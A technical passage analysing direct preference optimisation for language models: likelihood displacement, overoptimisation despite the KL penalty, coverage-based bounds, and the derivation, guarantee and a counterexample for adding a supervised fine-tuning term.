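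G and A together produce the squeezing effect described in the previous section. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and a step pushes down the last one. After a step of size 1, the most likely token rises to 80%, while the second falls from 20% to 14% and the third from 9.9% to 6%. The second and third tokens were not rejected, but they lose about ten percentage points in total, while the rejected token could lose at most 0.1. K can then carry the effect from the rejected response to similar passages in the chosen one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the analysis of squeezing used a simplified model of the network, so the exact size of the effect in a real network is less certain.

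*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, links the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that no longer challenge the model. The loss on such pairs is small, but DPO often fails to reduce their gradient enough. At β = 0.1, a pair whose log-ratios already differ by 10 still has a gradient weight of 0.27, compared with 0.5 at the start of training.

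Pipano and colleagues study the optimum instead of the training steps. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a faulty objective whose KL penalty covers only the recorded responses. Any optimum of that objective gives every recorded response at most 37% of its probability under π_ref, as long as some unrecorded response has at least as high a reward. The 37% comes from the KL divergence, to which each response contributes π_ref(y|x) · t log t, where t is now the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Over all responses these contributions sum to at least zero, but a single one can be negative, and it is lowest at t = 1/e ≈ 0.37. The same loss also follows from the correct objective, so the theorem shows only that displaced solutions are compatible with DPO, not that training will reach them.

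Once displacement begins, it seems to persist. Pipano and colleagues followed each chosen response in their training set through the four epochs described above. Of those whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% fell again in each of the next three. If every later change had been a coin flip, the figure would have been 12.5%. This rules out random fluctuation and is consistent with the DPO loss having no term that would raise a chosen response's probability again. The result comes from one model and one dataset at β = 0.01, and the figure may be lower under a stronger penalty.

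### When displacement harms quality

Quality can improve even as displacement lowers the probability of the chosen responses. Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against the average log-ratio of chosen responses on held-out data. As these responses became less likely, the win rate first rose and only later declined. They conclude that some fall in likelihood is not necessarily a problem and may even be needed for improvement, which agrees with the arithmetic above.

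The results of Pipano and colleagues after one epoch support this. DPO had lowered the probabilities of chosen responses more than their alternative loss had, with some extreme drops that the alternative avoided. But the two models scored almost the same on general benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures length-corrected win rate against a strong model, DPO reached 29.6% and the alternative 29.2%. A gap appeared only with further training. After four epochs, the DPO model won 34.7% of its comparisons with the original model, while the alternative still won 51.0%.

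By contrast, the refusal experiments in *Unintentional Unalignment* show severe harm. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* gives a milder example, in which both responses in a pair were good, with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. After standard preference training, the model's answers to that prompt became verbose and received low rewards. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that DPO reduced answer quality and also observed a marked fall in the likelihood of chosen responses, though this doesn't establish that one caused the other.

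These findings are compatible, because the harm depends on where the probability goes. A chosen summary may become half as likely because the model now prefers better summaries, which benefits the reader, but the same drop is a failure if the probability goes to compliance with a dangerous request. The log-probability of the chosen response falls equally in both cases, so keeping it high does not by itself prevent overoptimisation. For the same reason, when Razin and co-authors tested an added SFT term, its effect on the chosen responses was only part of what mattered.

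### Why the KL penalty does not prevent overoptimisation

DPO derives from an objective that penalises divergence from π_ref, and the previous section explained why its loss fails to apply that penalty to unrecorded responses. But even a learner that applied the penalty in full could overoptimise. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R_max. In the formula for the optimal policy, Z(x) is then at least 1, so

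π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(R_max/β).

Huang and colleagues note that a ratio of this order can occur. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Suppose π_ref gives a response a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its true reward is 0, like that of every other response, but its fitted reward is mistakenly 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the fitted reward gives this response a probability of 69%. The policy's KL divergence from π_ref is 5.7, so the KL penalty is 0.57, which is less than the expected fitted reward of 0.69. The policy is optimal for the learner's objective, yet it gives a useless answer most of the time.

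A larger β would prevent this, but it would also weaken the effect of correct rewards. Huang and colleagues show that the resulting loss in DPO's performance is unacceptable unless β shrinks as the dataset grows. If β were 1/√n, for example, it would be 0.01 for 10,000 comparisons, and the bound on the ratio would be e¹⁰⁰. They also construct a small problem with four responses in which no choice of β balances these two effects well.

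Rafailov and colleagues offer a further reason why a small β is risky, based on how a language model builds an answer token by token. On their reading, DPO implicitly assigns a value to every unfinished answer, namely

β log Σ π_ref(token) exp(value after token/β).

The value of an unfinished answer is close to an average over the next tokens when β is large and approaches the maximum when β is small. Suppose one continuation has a probability of 1% and an overestimated value of 1, while all others have a value of 0. The unfinished answer then has a value of 0.02 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. Overestimating one rare continuation therefore raises the value of the text before it, even if no recorded response contains that continuation.

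Experimental results conflict on how well β controls the distance from π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues found a clear relation between β and the final KL divergence for all three losses, but Cherednichenko and Klypa report that changing β in DPO did not predictably limit the drift. The latter used safety data and different models, so the relation may depend on the setting.

### Dependence on all-policy concentrability

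The size of these errors can be tied to the coverage coefficient C. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward on responses drawn from π_ref, and let Δ(x, y) be the error on one response. For any policy π,

E_π|Δ| = E_π_ref[(π/π_ref)|Δ|] ≤ √(E_π_ref[(π/π_ref)²]) · √(E_π_ref[Δ²]) = √C · ε.

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the last step holds because averaging (π/π_ref)² over π_ref gives the same result as averaging π/π_ref over π.

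In the example with the rare response, ε is only 0.01 because π_ref almost never produces the one response with a wrong reward. The policy that exploits this error has C ≈ 4,730, so √C · ε is 0.69, exactly the amount by which the learner overestimates the policy's reward. A thousand held-out comparisons drawn from π_ref would probably not include that response, so the held-out loss can be low even when the estimate of the final policy's reward is far off.

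To bound how far the learned policy falls short of a target, one has to add the error about the target and the error about the learned policy itself. Huang and colleagues write the result, up to constants, as

shortfall ≲ √((C_target + C_learned) · ε²).

A pessimistic method can remove the second coefficient, but DPO does not, so its guarantee depends on all-policy concentrability. Huang and colleagues say that the bound is tight for methods like DPO, meaning that a better analysis could not remove this dependence in general.

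Huang and colleagues rely on two earlier results. One is the 2023 result by Zhu and co-authors mentioned in the first section, which covers policies whose probabilities are proportional to exp(φ(x, y)·θ), where φ is a fixed list of features and θ the parameters. Zhu and co-authors also propose a pessimistic algorithm for this class that depends only on the coverage of the target. The other result is from Song and co-authors (2024), whom Huang and colleagues cite for the conclusion that the amount of data DPO needs grows with all-policy concentrability, even when the data cover the target well.

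This dependence is a problem because the coverage coefficient can be exponentially large. DPO needs a policy class that contains the optimal policy for its objective, and that policy may raise some probabilities by a factor of order exp(R_max/β). The largest coverage coefficient, when defined by the maximum ratio, is then at least of the same order. With a coefficient of 22,000, a guarantee would already require an enormous dataset. A larger dataset calls for a smaller β, and the guarantee is then too weak to be useful.

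These worst-case results do not predict every feature of the experiments. A 6.9-billion-parameter model can presumably represent a wider range of policies than a 1-billion-parameter model, so its largest coverage coefficient should be no smaller. Yet the larger model overoptimised less in the tests of Rafailov and colleagues, probably because it extrapolated better from the recorded responses to new ones. A bound that assumes the worst about every uncovered response does not account for this.

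## How a worst-case reward becomes a supervised fine-tuning term

The pessimist in the first section subtracts a margin of error from every estimated reward. This is hard to do for a language model. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody has a reliable way to compute such margins for large neural networks. An alternative from earlier theory is to collect all reward functions that fit the data well and choose the policy with the best worst-case value over that set, but this is also impractical at this scale. Liu and colleagues replaced the set with a penalty and showed that the resulting problem reduces to the DPO loss plus an SFT term. They call the method Regularized Preference Optimization.

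### The maximin objective

Let L(r) be the data loss of a reward function r, that is, the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the recorded comparisons. Maximum likelihood minimises this quantity. Liu and colleagues look for the policy π that maximises

min over r of { η · (E_π[r(x, y)] − E_base[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)) + L(r) }.

E_base is the average over responses from a baseline policy, π_base, and η is a positive weight.

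The formula describes a game in which a learner picks a policy and an opponent then picks the reward function that will judge it. The opponent tries to make the policy score badly, but L(r) penalizes rewards that fit the data poorly. The opponent's choice stays close to the maximum-likelihood reward when η is small and can move far from it when η is large.

In the first section's example, response A won 280 of 400 comparisons with a third response, and B won 4 of 5. Suppose the baseline policy always gives the third response. If the learner always answers with A, setting the derivative to zero shows that the opponent's best reward is the one maximum likelihood would produce if A had won 405η fewer comparisons, where 405 is the size of the dataset. With η = 0.005, the value Liu and colleagues use in their experiments, this removes about two wins. A's record drops to 278 out of 400, and its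 reward relative to the third response falls only from 0.85 to 0.82. If the learner always answers with B, B's record drops to 2 out of 5, and its reward falls from 1.39 to −0.43. The reward falls much more for the response with fewer comparisons, even though nobody has computed a margin of error.

The objective subtracts the baseline's average reward because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Without this subtraction, the opponent could lower the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount. The data loss would not change, but the value of every policy would fall by that amount, without limit if rewards are unbounded. The objective could then no longer distinguish between policies. The subtraction cancels any such shift. For a fixed reward function, it doesn't change which policy is best, since it doesn't involve π, so it affects only the opponent's choice of reward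 function.

The KL penalty doesn't involve r, so it doesn't affect the opponent's choice. Liu and colleagues judge the final policy by its expected reward alone, but they include the penalty in the objective because the next steps depend on it.

### From the maximin objective to a single loss

Solving the problem as it stands would require a new worst-case reward for every candidate policy. The derivation avoids this in four steps.

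It begins by exchanging the maximum and the minimum, so that the opponent moves first:

min over r of max over π of { η · (E_π[r(x, y)] − E_base[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)) + L(r) }.

After the exchange, the opponent chooses a reward knowing that the learner will respond with the best policy for it. The exchange is valid only if the class of reward functions meets certain conditions, which the next section covers.

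The next step solves the inner maximisation. The part that depends on π is the RLHF objective. By the derivation of DPO, its maximum, reached at the reweighted reference policy π_r, is the average of β log Z(x) over prompts. The problem is now a minimisation over rewards only:

min over r of { η · E_base[β log Z(x) − r(x, y)] + L(r) }.

The third step removes Z(x), which nobody can compute, with the substitution that DPO uses, r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). This gives

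β log Z(x) − r(x, y) = −β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Finally, the same substitution turns L(r) into the DPO loss, as before. The term with log π_ref(y|x) is a constant that training cannot change, so it can go. With the model in training, π_θ, in place of π_r, what remains is

L_DPO(θ) + ηβ · E_base[−log π_θ(y|x)].

The added term is the standard loss for imitating the baseline policy's responses, with an SFT weight of α = ηβ. The Bradley–Terry model made it necessary to subtract the baseline reward r(x, y), and this subtraction also cancels β log Z(x), which makes the loss computable.

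In the example, suppose that π_ref gives A, B and the third response equal probability, and let β = 0.1. With DPO alone, the policy answers with B 99.5% of the time. Adding an SFT term with a weight of only ηβ = 0.0005 reduces this to 30%, and the policy answers with A the other 70% of the time. The solution is a mixture because a response loses 405η wins multiplied by the probability that the policy gives it, so the deduction grows as the policy uses the response more. At 30%, B loses about 0.6 of its four wins, which puts its reward slightly below A's.

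### Why a penalty on value amounts to imitation

After the exchange, the opponent picks the reward that minimizes the data loss plus η times the advantage of that reward's optimal policy over the baseline. The advantage here is the gain in reward minus the KL penalty. The third step shows that it equals −β times the average log-ratio of the baseline responses.

The optimal policy for a reward function moves probability away from the baseline policy's responses if other responses score much higher, and otherwise leaves it there. Preferring reward functions that allow little improvement over the baseline therefore means preferring policies that still give the baseline's responses. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to do this by imitating those responses.

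The same identity expresses likelihood displacement in units of reward, with the chosen responses as the baseline. If their average log-ratio falls to −2 at β = 0.1, the implicit reward predicts an advantage of 0.2 over them. If it falls to −20, the predicted advantage is 2, which is more than the reward gap implied by an 80% win rate. The DPO loss can be the same in both cases, as the table in the second section showed, but the SFT term differs because it increases by η for each unit of predicted advantage.

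The SFT term also penalises inflated rewards for responses that nobody compared. The data loss contains only the rewards of recorded responses, but the normalising factor Z(x) contains the rewards of all responses, so an inflated reward for any other response lowers the probability of the baseline responses. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset has a single comparison, in which the best response beat the middling one. Any policy that never gives the middling response minimises the DPO loss, including one that gives the worst response half the time. With an SFT term on the chosen response, the policy that minimises the loss always gives the best response.

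That is the right answer here, but only because the best response is in the dataset. If the uncompared response had a true reward of 2 instead of 0, the loss and the resulting policy would be the same. Pessimistic methods usually have this limitation.

### Two related derivations

All three derivations of the term date from May 2024. Cen and colleagues start from what is the halfway point for Liu and colleagues, a reward fit with a penalty on the value of the reward's own optimal policy. Their method, called VPO, minimises

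data loss of r + η · max over π of (E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)).

(They sum the data loss over the comparisons instead of averaging it, so their weight corresponds to η times the number of comparisons.) This penalty has no baseline reward. To stop the opponent from lowering all rewards together, Cen and colleagues allow only reward functions whose average is zero under a fixed calibration policy. This excludes no policy, because adding a constant to a reward function changes its average but not its optimal policy. Since the calibration policy's average reward is zero, subtracting it changes nothing, and the algebra above applies with the calibration policy as the baseline. The result is again the DPO loss plus an SFT term.

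Cen and colleagues then reverse the argument to show that the penalty is pessimistic. The objective is concave in the policy and, under their assumptions, convex in the reward, so the fitted reward and its optimal policy form a saddle point: changing the policy alone cannot raise the objective, and changing the reward alone cannot lower it. The policy therefore also has the best worst-case value over a set of rewards whose loss on the data is close to the minimum. This is nearly the earlier theory's formulation, except that the set's width depends on the policy and the penalty weight and does not have to be estimated. Cen and colleagues' guarantees assume that the reward is a linear function of known features, while Liu and colleagues allow more general classes of reward functions.

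*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* starts from an explicit set S of plausible reward functions and always uses π_ref as the baseline. It seeks the policy that maximises

min over r in S of { E_π[r(x, y)] − E_π_ref[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) }.

After the exchange, the learner responds to each reward r with π_r, the policy that is optimal for it. The expected reward of π_r exceeds that of π_ref by β[KL(π_r‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_r)]. Subtracting the penalty, β KL(π_r‖π_ref), leaves β KL(π_ref‖π_r). The pessimistic policy therefore minimizes KL(π_ref‖π_r) among all policies that are optimal for some reward in S.

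Unlike the RLHF penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), the forward divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), is large when the policy rarely gives responses that are common under π_ref. Up to a constant, it is the SFT loss on samples from π_ref. The example policy in the second section puts 99% of its probability on a string of nonsense. Its KL(π‖π_ref) is about 49, but its forward divergence is only ln 100 ≈ 4.6, since every other response becomes 100 times less likely. The forward divergence would also be about 4.6 if the 99% had gone to an excellent answer that π_ref hardly ever gives, because the SFT term penalizes moving probability away from the baseline's responses, regardless of where it goes.

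The theorem in that paper needs one correction, because it allows S to be a finite list of rewards, while the exchange requires a convex set, one that contains every weighted average of its members. Suppose there are two responses, equally likely under π_ref, and S contains one reward that gives 1 to the first and 0 to the second and another that does the reverse. Moving away from π_ref in either direction lowers the worst-case value, so the pessimistic policy is π_ref. But the policy given by the theorem is optimal for one of the two rewards. Adding the rewards' weighted averages to S fixes this, because their equal average gives both responses the same reward and so has π_ref as its optimal policy.

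The paper's version for DPO avoids this difficulty, at least for an unrestricted policy class. It adds a weighted forward divergence to the DPO loss. The policy that minimises this sum is the closest to π_ref among all policies whose DPO loss is no higher than its own, because a closer one would have a lower total. The corresponding set S contains all rewards whose DPO loss is within some tolerance of the minimum. This set is convex because the DPO loss is a convex function of the reward.

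### The choice of baseline policy

Cen and colleagues describe the different methods as the same idea with different calibration policies. They suggest two choices. The first is π_ref, which gives the forward divergence. The second, which they suggest as a heuristic, is the chosen responses, which give an objective similar to one that others had already proposed on practical grounds. Liu and colleagues require at minimum that the data cover the baseline policy, and they use the chosen responses in their experiments.

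The example with A and B shows what difference the choice makes. For any baseline, the solution is the one that maximum likelihood would give if each response y had 405η · (π(y) − π_base(y)) fewer wins. A response that the policy gives more often than the baseline does thus loses wins, and one that it gives less often gains them. With η = 0.005, β = 0.1 and a uniform π_ref, the policies are:

| Objective | A | B | Third response |
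|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 0.5% | 99.5% | under 0.01% |
| DPO+SFT, baseline: third response only | 70% | 30% | 0.02% |
| DPO+SFT, baseline: chosen responses | 70% | 30% | 0.01% |
| DPO+SFT, baseline: π_ref | 43% | 57% | 0.01% |

Imitating the third response keeps B's probability down as effectively as imitating the chosen responses, even though the third response loses most of its comparisons. The supervised fine-tuning term has such a small weight that it barely makes the third response more likely. The term mainly lowers rewards that are far above the baseline, and B's is the easiest to lower because only five comparisons support it. The reference policy works less well as a baseline here because it generates B a third of the time. Imitating it keeps B likely even though the dataset contains little evidence about B, which illustrates why the data should cover the baseline.

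A poor baseline is harmless only while the weight η is small. As η grows, the policy approaches the baseline policy, so imitating good responses is safer.

The baseline also determines what happens to rejected responses. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* analyses a single pair under the assumption that π_ref produced both responses. The SFT term then trains the model to imitate the rejected response as well as the chosen one. With the chosen response's probability held fixed and a weight of ηβ on each response, the loss is lowest when the implicit reward margin is ln((1 − η)/η), or about 5.3 for η = 0.005. Under DPO alone, or with an SFT term on the chosen response only, the margin would grow without limit. A finite margin is sensible when the preference rests on a single comparison, but here it requires training the model to imitate the rejected response.

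### The SFT term and the SFT stage

An earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning usually produces π_ref. That stage ends before preference training begins, whereas the SFT term is part of the preference loss and applies at every training step.

An SFT term differs from fine-tuning before preference training, even when both use the chosen responses. The earlier fine-tuning makes those responses likely at the start of preference training, while the SFT term opposes any later fall in their probability. The derivations above justify only the SFT term, because the penalty on the reward has to apply while the reward is being fitted to the comparisons.

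Liu and colleagues also distinguish their term from the PTX loss, an added imitation loss on the model's pretraining text. The PTX loss has the same form but uses different data and doesn't follow from their objective. They note that imitating the chosen responses adds no computation, since DPO already calculates the log-probabilities of these responses. If the baseline were π_ref instead, developers would have to generate new responses, unless they could treat the recorded ones as samples from π_ref.

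### Reversing the sign

Pessimism is the wrong approach when a learner can request new comparisons during training, because it keeps the learner away from responses it could still learn more about. The standard alternative is optimism, which means acting on the most favourable reward that the data allow. The policy does well if that reward is accurate, and otherwise the new comparisons expose the error.

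Cen and colleagues obtain optimism by changing one sign. They subtract the value of the reward's own optimal policy from the data loss instead of adding it, so the fit favours rewards that promise a large improvement. The same algebra gives

L_DPO(θ) + α · E_base[log π_θ(y|x)],

which makes the baseline responses less likely.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, arrive at nearly the same objective. In each round of their method, the current policy gives one response to a prompt and π_ref gives another, and a human or AI judge compares them. The next policy then minimises the DPO loss on all comparisons so far plus α times the summed log-probabilities of the responses from π_ref. The baseline is thus π_ref, as in the pessimistic DPO loss with the forward divergence, but the log-probability term has the opposite sign.

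Xie and colleagues also prove that collecting new comparisons is not enough without such a push. Their example has only two responses, and π_ref rarely gives the better one. For small β, online DPO, which samples from its current policy, has a constant probability of staying at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

With a fixed dataset, the reversed term would make overoptimisation worse. In the example with A and B, with the third response as the baseline, it would give B up to two extra wins. B lost only one of its five comparisons, so its fitted reward would grow without limit. An online learner would soon receive more comparisons of B and could correct the error, but an offline learner could not.

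The sign also affects how hard the objective is to minimise. Both −log π_r(y|x) and the DPO loss are convex in the reward, so their sum is convex, but subtracting −log π_r(y|x) instead can make the objective non-convex. Xie and colleagues find that their objective is non-convex in general, even for policies whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a linear function, and they attribute this to the optimistic term.

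## The guarantee for DPO+SFT, its conditions and a counterexample

The derivation explains where the SFT term comes from, but not how good the resulting policy is. Liu and colleagues prove a bound for the maximin objective, then extend it to DPO+SFT under a condition on the reward functions. Huang and colleagues reply with a small problem that violates this condition, in which the maximin objective succeeds but DPO+SFT fails.

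### The bound for the maximin objective

The learner has N comparisons and a reward class, which is a set of candidate reward functions. The theorem assumes that this set contains the true reward and that every reward in it lies between 0 and R. It compares the learned policy with any target policy π whose responses π_ref could also produce. The shortfall is the target's expected true reward minus that of the learned policy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

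shortfall ≤ [√6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C_pair² + 1) · ι + 4 KL(π‖π_ref)] / (4√N),

provided that the learner sets

β = 1/√N and η = √24 · ι / ((1 + e^R)² · √N).

ι measures the size of the reward class. It equals √ln(M/δ), where M is the smallest number of reward functions needed for every member of the class to lie within 1/(6(1 + e^R)N) of one of them. For a finite class, M is at most the number of its members.

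Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound, apart from slow growth in ι. Both β and η shrink roughly as 1/√N, so the SFT weight α = ηβ shrinks roughly as 1/N. The weight can shrink because a learner with more comparisons needs less pessimism.

C_pair is a coverage coefficient for pairs of responses. The error of a candidate reward r on a pair is the true difference in reward minus the difference according to r. The ratio for r is its mean error when one response comes from the target policy and the other from the baseline policy, divided by its root-mean-square error on recorded pairs. C_pair is the largest such ratio over the reward class, or zero if none is positive. It is large when some reward is nearly right on the data but badly underrates the target relative to the baseline.

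Suppose that pairs occur as often as in the example with responses A and B, 400 with A and 5 with B, that the baseline policy always gives the third response, and that the class contains every possible reward. Then C_pair is √(405/400) ≈ 1.006 for the policy that always answers with A and √(405/5) = 9 for the one that always answers with B, so the factor C_pair² + 1 is about 2 for A and 82 for B. For a response that nobody compared, C_pair would be infinite in this class. It can be finite in a smaller class where the rewards of different responses depend on a few shared features.

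C_pair is closely related to the coefficient C of the earlier sections. If π_ref is the baseline and the two responses in each recorded pair are independent draws from it, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives C_pair² ≤ C. The shortfall then grows at most as C/√N, which is worse than the √(C/N) that pessimism can achieve when rewards are observed directly. Barla and colleagues note that the better rate requires knowing the coverage in advance. The reason is visible in η: dividing it by C_pair would replace C_pair² + 1 with 2C_pair, but nobody knows C_pair. (In one comparison Barla and colleagues credit DPO+SFT with a data requirement that grows as C⁴. That puts C in the place of C_pair, and by the inequality above C² is enough.)

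### Why only the target's coverage matters

The proof starts from two facts about the learned policy, π̂. It has the highest worst-case value of all policies, so its worst-case value is at least the target's. And its worst-case value cannot exceed what the true reward r* would give it, because the opponent could have chosen r*. Together they yield

shortfall ≤ max over r of { e(r) + [L(r*) − L(r)]/η } + β KL(π‖π_ref),

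where e(r) is the mean amount by which r underrates the target's advantage over the baseline. The learned policy no longer appears in the maximum, so the data need not cover it.

Let Δ be the root-mean-square error of r on recorded pairs. By the definition of C_pair, e(r) is at most C_pair · Δ. But a reward with a large Δ also fits the recorded verdicts worse. Liu and colleagues show that, with high probability and for every r in the class,

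L(r*) − L(r) ≤ −2κ²Δ² + 3ι²/N, with κ = 1/(1 + e^R)².

The gain C_pair · Δ rises in proportion to Δ and the cost 2κ²Δ²/η rises with its square, so their difference never exceeds C_pair² η/(8κ²). Hence

shortfall ≤ C_pair² η/(8κ²) + 3ι²/(ηN) + β KL(π‖π_ref).

A large η makes the learner too cautious and increases C_pair² η/(8κ²), while a small η leaves overestimated rewards uncorrected and increases 3ι²/(ηN). Plain DPO corresponds to η = 0, where this argument gives no guarantee. The theorem's η makes the two terms equal when C_pair = 1.

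### What the bound says about 60,000 comparisons

Liu and colleagues trained one of their models on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts. The table evaluates the bound for N = 60,000, a tiny reward class of 1,000 functions, and δ = 0.05. It omits the KL term, which adds only 0.02 when the target's divergence from π_ref is 5.

| Range of rewards | Highest possible win rate | Largest possible shortfall | Bound, C_pair = 1 | Bound, C_pair = 2 | Bound, C_pair = 4 |
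|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 73% | 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 1.85 |
| R = 5 | 99.3% | 5 | 351 | 878 | 2,986 |

No policy can fall short by more than R, so a bound above R is uninformative. At R = 1 the theorem is informative for well-covered targets, but no response can beat another more than 73% of the time, which rules out even the 80% win rate used as an example throughout. At R = 5 the bound exceeds 5 in every column, and at C_pair = 1 it would take about 300 million comparisons to bring it below 5.

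The factor (1 + e^R)² causes this, as it rises from 14 at R = 1 to about 22,300 at R = 5. It reflects a real difficulty. A response that is better by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons and one that is better by 6 wins 99.8%, so the two cases are hard to tell apart using verdicts. Barla and colleagues cite a conjecture that some exponential dependence on R is unavoidable with offline data.

Part of the factor, however, comes from a loose step in the proof, which uses κ as the lower bound on the slope of the sigmoid between −R and R, although the slope there is at least e^R · κ. Two other steps, which relate distances between probability distributions, use inequalities that are each too strong by a factor of 2, which makes the bound too small. Fixing all three steps would replace 22,300 with about 300. At R = 5 and C_pair = 1, the bound would then be 4.7, still nearly the whole range.

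The size of the reward class matters even more for real models. By a rough count, a class with d adjustable parameters has ln M ≈ d · ln(1/ε), where ε is the required precision. At N = 60,000 and R = 1, ln M is about 14 per parameter, so even with C_pair = 1 the bound is already empty at about 15 parameters, and a language model has billions. In the tabular case, where every response to every prompt has its own free reward, Barla and colleagues put ln M at roughly the number of prompts times the number of responses times ln N, which is astronomically large for text. Bounds of this type are usually empty for large neural networks, so this isn't a special weakness of DPO+SFT. The theorem still shows which quantities the shortfall depends on, and that it doesn't depend on the coverage of the learned policy.

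The settings the theorem prescribes are not usable as numerical values either. Its η depends on the assumed R and class size. For the class in the table, η would be 0.0046 at R = 1, close to the 0.005 that Liu and colleagues chose by validation, but about 0.000003 at R = 5.

### The condition for exchanging maximum and minimum

So far the guarantee covers a game in which the learner moves first and the opponent responds with the worst reward. DPO+SFT is derived from the same game with the order of moves reversed. Moving second is an advantage, so the value of the game to the learner is at least as high when the opponent moves first. The two orders give the same policy only if the two values are equal.

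Liu and colleagues use Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem to show that the max-min and min-max values are equal. The theorem requires the objective to be concave in the policy. This holds because the learner may choose any distribution over the responses that π_ref can produce, expected reward is linear in that distribution, and the negative KL penalty is concave.

On the opponent's side, the reward class has to be compact, which roughly means closed and bounded, and the objective has to be convex-like on it. Take any two rewards r1 and r2 in the class and any weight λ between 0 and 1. The class must then contain a reward r3 for which, whatever the policy,

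objective(r3) ≤ λ · objective(r1) + (1 − λ) · objective(r2).

If the class is convex, the weighted average λr1 + (1 − λ)r2 satisfies the condition, because the objective is the sum of terms linear in the reward and the convex data loss. Liu and colleagues give two examples of convex classes: rewards that are linear in fixed features and rewards with a common limit on how fast they can change.

The derivation needs the two games to end in the same policy as well as have equal values. The KL penalty gives every reward exactly one best policy. When the values are equal, the maximin policy must be a best response to the opponent's reward, so it is that one policy. The policy that minimises the DPO+SFT loss is therefore the maximin policy, and the bound applies to it (Liu and colleagues' Corollary 5.7).

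For a language model, the reward class consists of the implicit rewards of all models the network can represent. The best policy for the average λr1 + (1 − λ)r2 is proportional to π1^λ · π2^(1−λ), where π1 and π2 are the best policies for r1 and r2. The class is therefore convex only if, for any two parameter settings, there is a third whose probabilities for whole responses are the normalised weighted geometric mean of the other two. A fixed-size network does not guarantee this. The corollary also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

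For linear rewards, convexity holds, but researchers disagree about what follows from it. Huang and colleagues describe Cen and colleagues' results for this case as similar to those of Liu and colleagues, whereas Barla and colleagues point to a factor in one of Cen and colleagues' theorems that still depends on the coverage of all policies.

A further corollary extends the guarantee to new prompts. If no prompt is more than k times as common in use as in training, the bound against the optimal policy grows by a factor of k. Liu and colleagues support this condition for their benchmarks with plots in which training and benchmark prompts overlap. But the plots show only two dimensions of a 1,536-dimensional representation, and the prompts could differ greatly in the others.

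### A problem in which DPO+SFT fails

Huang and colleagues construct a problem with two prompts and a reward class of two functions, r1 and r2, where r1 is the true reward. The prompt that matters has four responses, and the probabilities of three of them under π_ref depend on the number of comparisons, n. The table shows the problem for n = 100 and β = 0.1, the value the theorem prescribes for this n.

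| Response | Probability under π_ref | r1 (true) | r2 | Best policy for r2 | Best policy for the average of r1 and r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 97.4% |
| a1 | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.01% | 1.0% |
| a2 | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 59.6% | 1.0% |
| a3 | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Response a0 is safe because its reward is 0.5 under both reward functions. π_ref gives a0 half the time, so the policy that always answers with a0 has C = 2. One of the rare responses, a1 and a2, is excellent and the other is worthless, and we can only learn which from a comparison that includes a1 or a2.

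Often there is no such comparison. Each of the 100 comparisons draws two responses, so the chance that the whole dataset lacks both rare responses is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. About half of the comparisons concern the other prompt, where r1 and r2 agree, so the data fail to separate the two rewards in about 37% of cases. (Huang and colleagues state a chance of at least 6% for every n from 2 upwards. Their proof counts one draw per comparison instead of two, but the correct count still gives at least 6.25%.)

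In such a dataset r1 and r2 have the same data loss, so the DPO objective does not distinguish between them. If DPO returns r2, the weights in the formula for the optimal policy are ½ · e⁵ ≈ 74.2 for a0 and 0.005 · e¹⁰ ≈ 110.1 for a2, with about 0.5 for the other two together. The policy then gives a2, the worthless response, 60% of the time. Its expected true reward on this prompt is 0.20, against 0.50 for the safe policy. The general formula in Huang and colleagues' proof also gives 0.20 for n = 100 and β = 0.1.

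The SFT term doesn't distinguish the policies for r1 and r2. With π_ref as the baseline, it adds η times the advantage of a reward's best policy over π_ref, measured under that reward. Swapping a1 and a2 turns r1 into r2 and leaves π_ref unchanged, so the advantage is the same for both rewards. The forward divergence KL(π_ref‖π) is also the same, at 2.67 for both policies. Imitating the chosen responses doesn't distinguish the policies either, because the dataset contains only a0 and a3 on this prompt, and each has the same probability under both policies. DPO+SFT can therefore return the policy for r2 whatever the SFT weight.

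### What changes when the class includes mixtures

Now let the class also contain every weighted average of r1 and r2. The average with weight λ on r1 gives a1 a reward of λ and a2 a reward of 1 − λ. All these rewards fit the data equally well, because they differ only on responses that nobody compared. DPO alone still doesn't distinguish between them.

The SFT term is not. The expected reward under π_ref is the same for every λ, so the term depends on λ only through log Z, where

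Z = ½e⁵ + 0.005 · e^(10λ) + 0.005 · e^(10(1−λ)) + 0.49.

The sum is smallest at λ = ½, where it is 76.2, down from 184.8. The forward divergence falls from 2.67 to 1.78. Any positive SFT weight therefore selects the midpoint, which gives each rare response a reward of 0.5, no more than the safe response gets. The resulting policy outputs a0 97% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.497.

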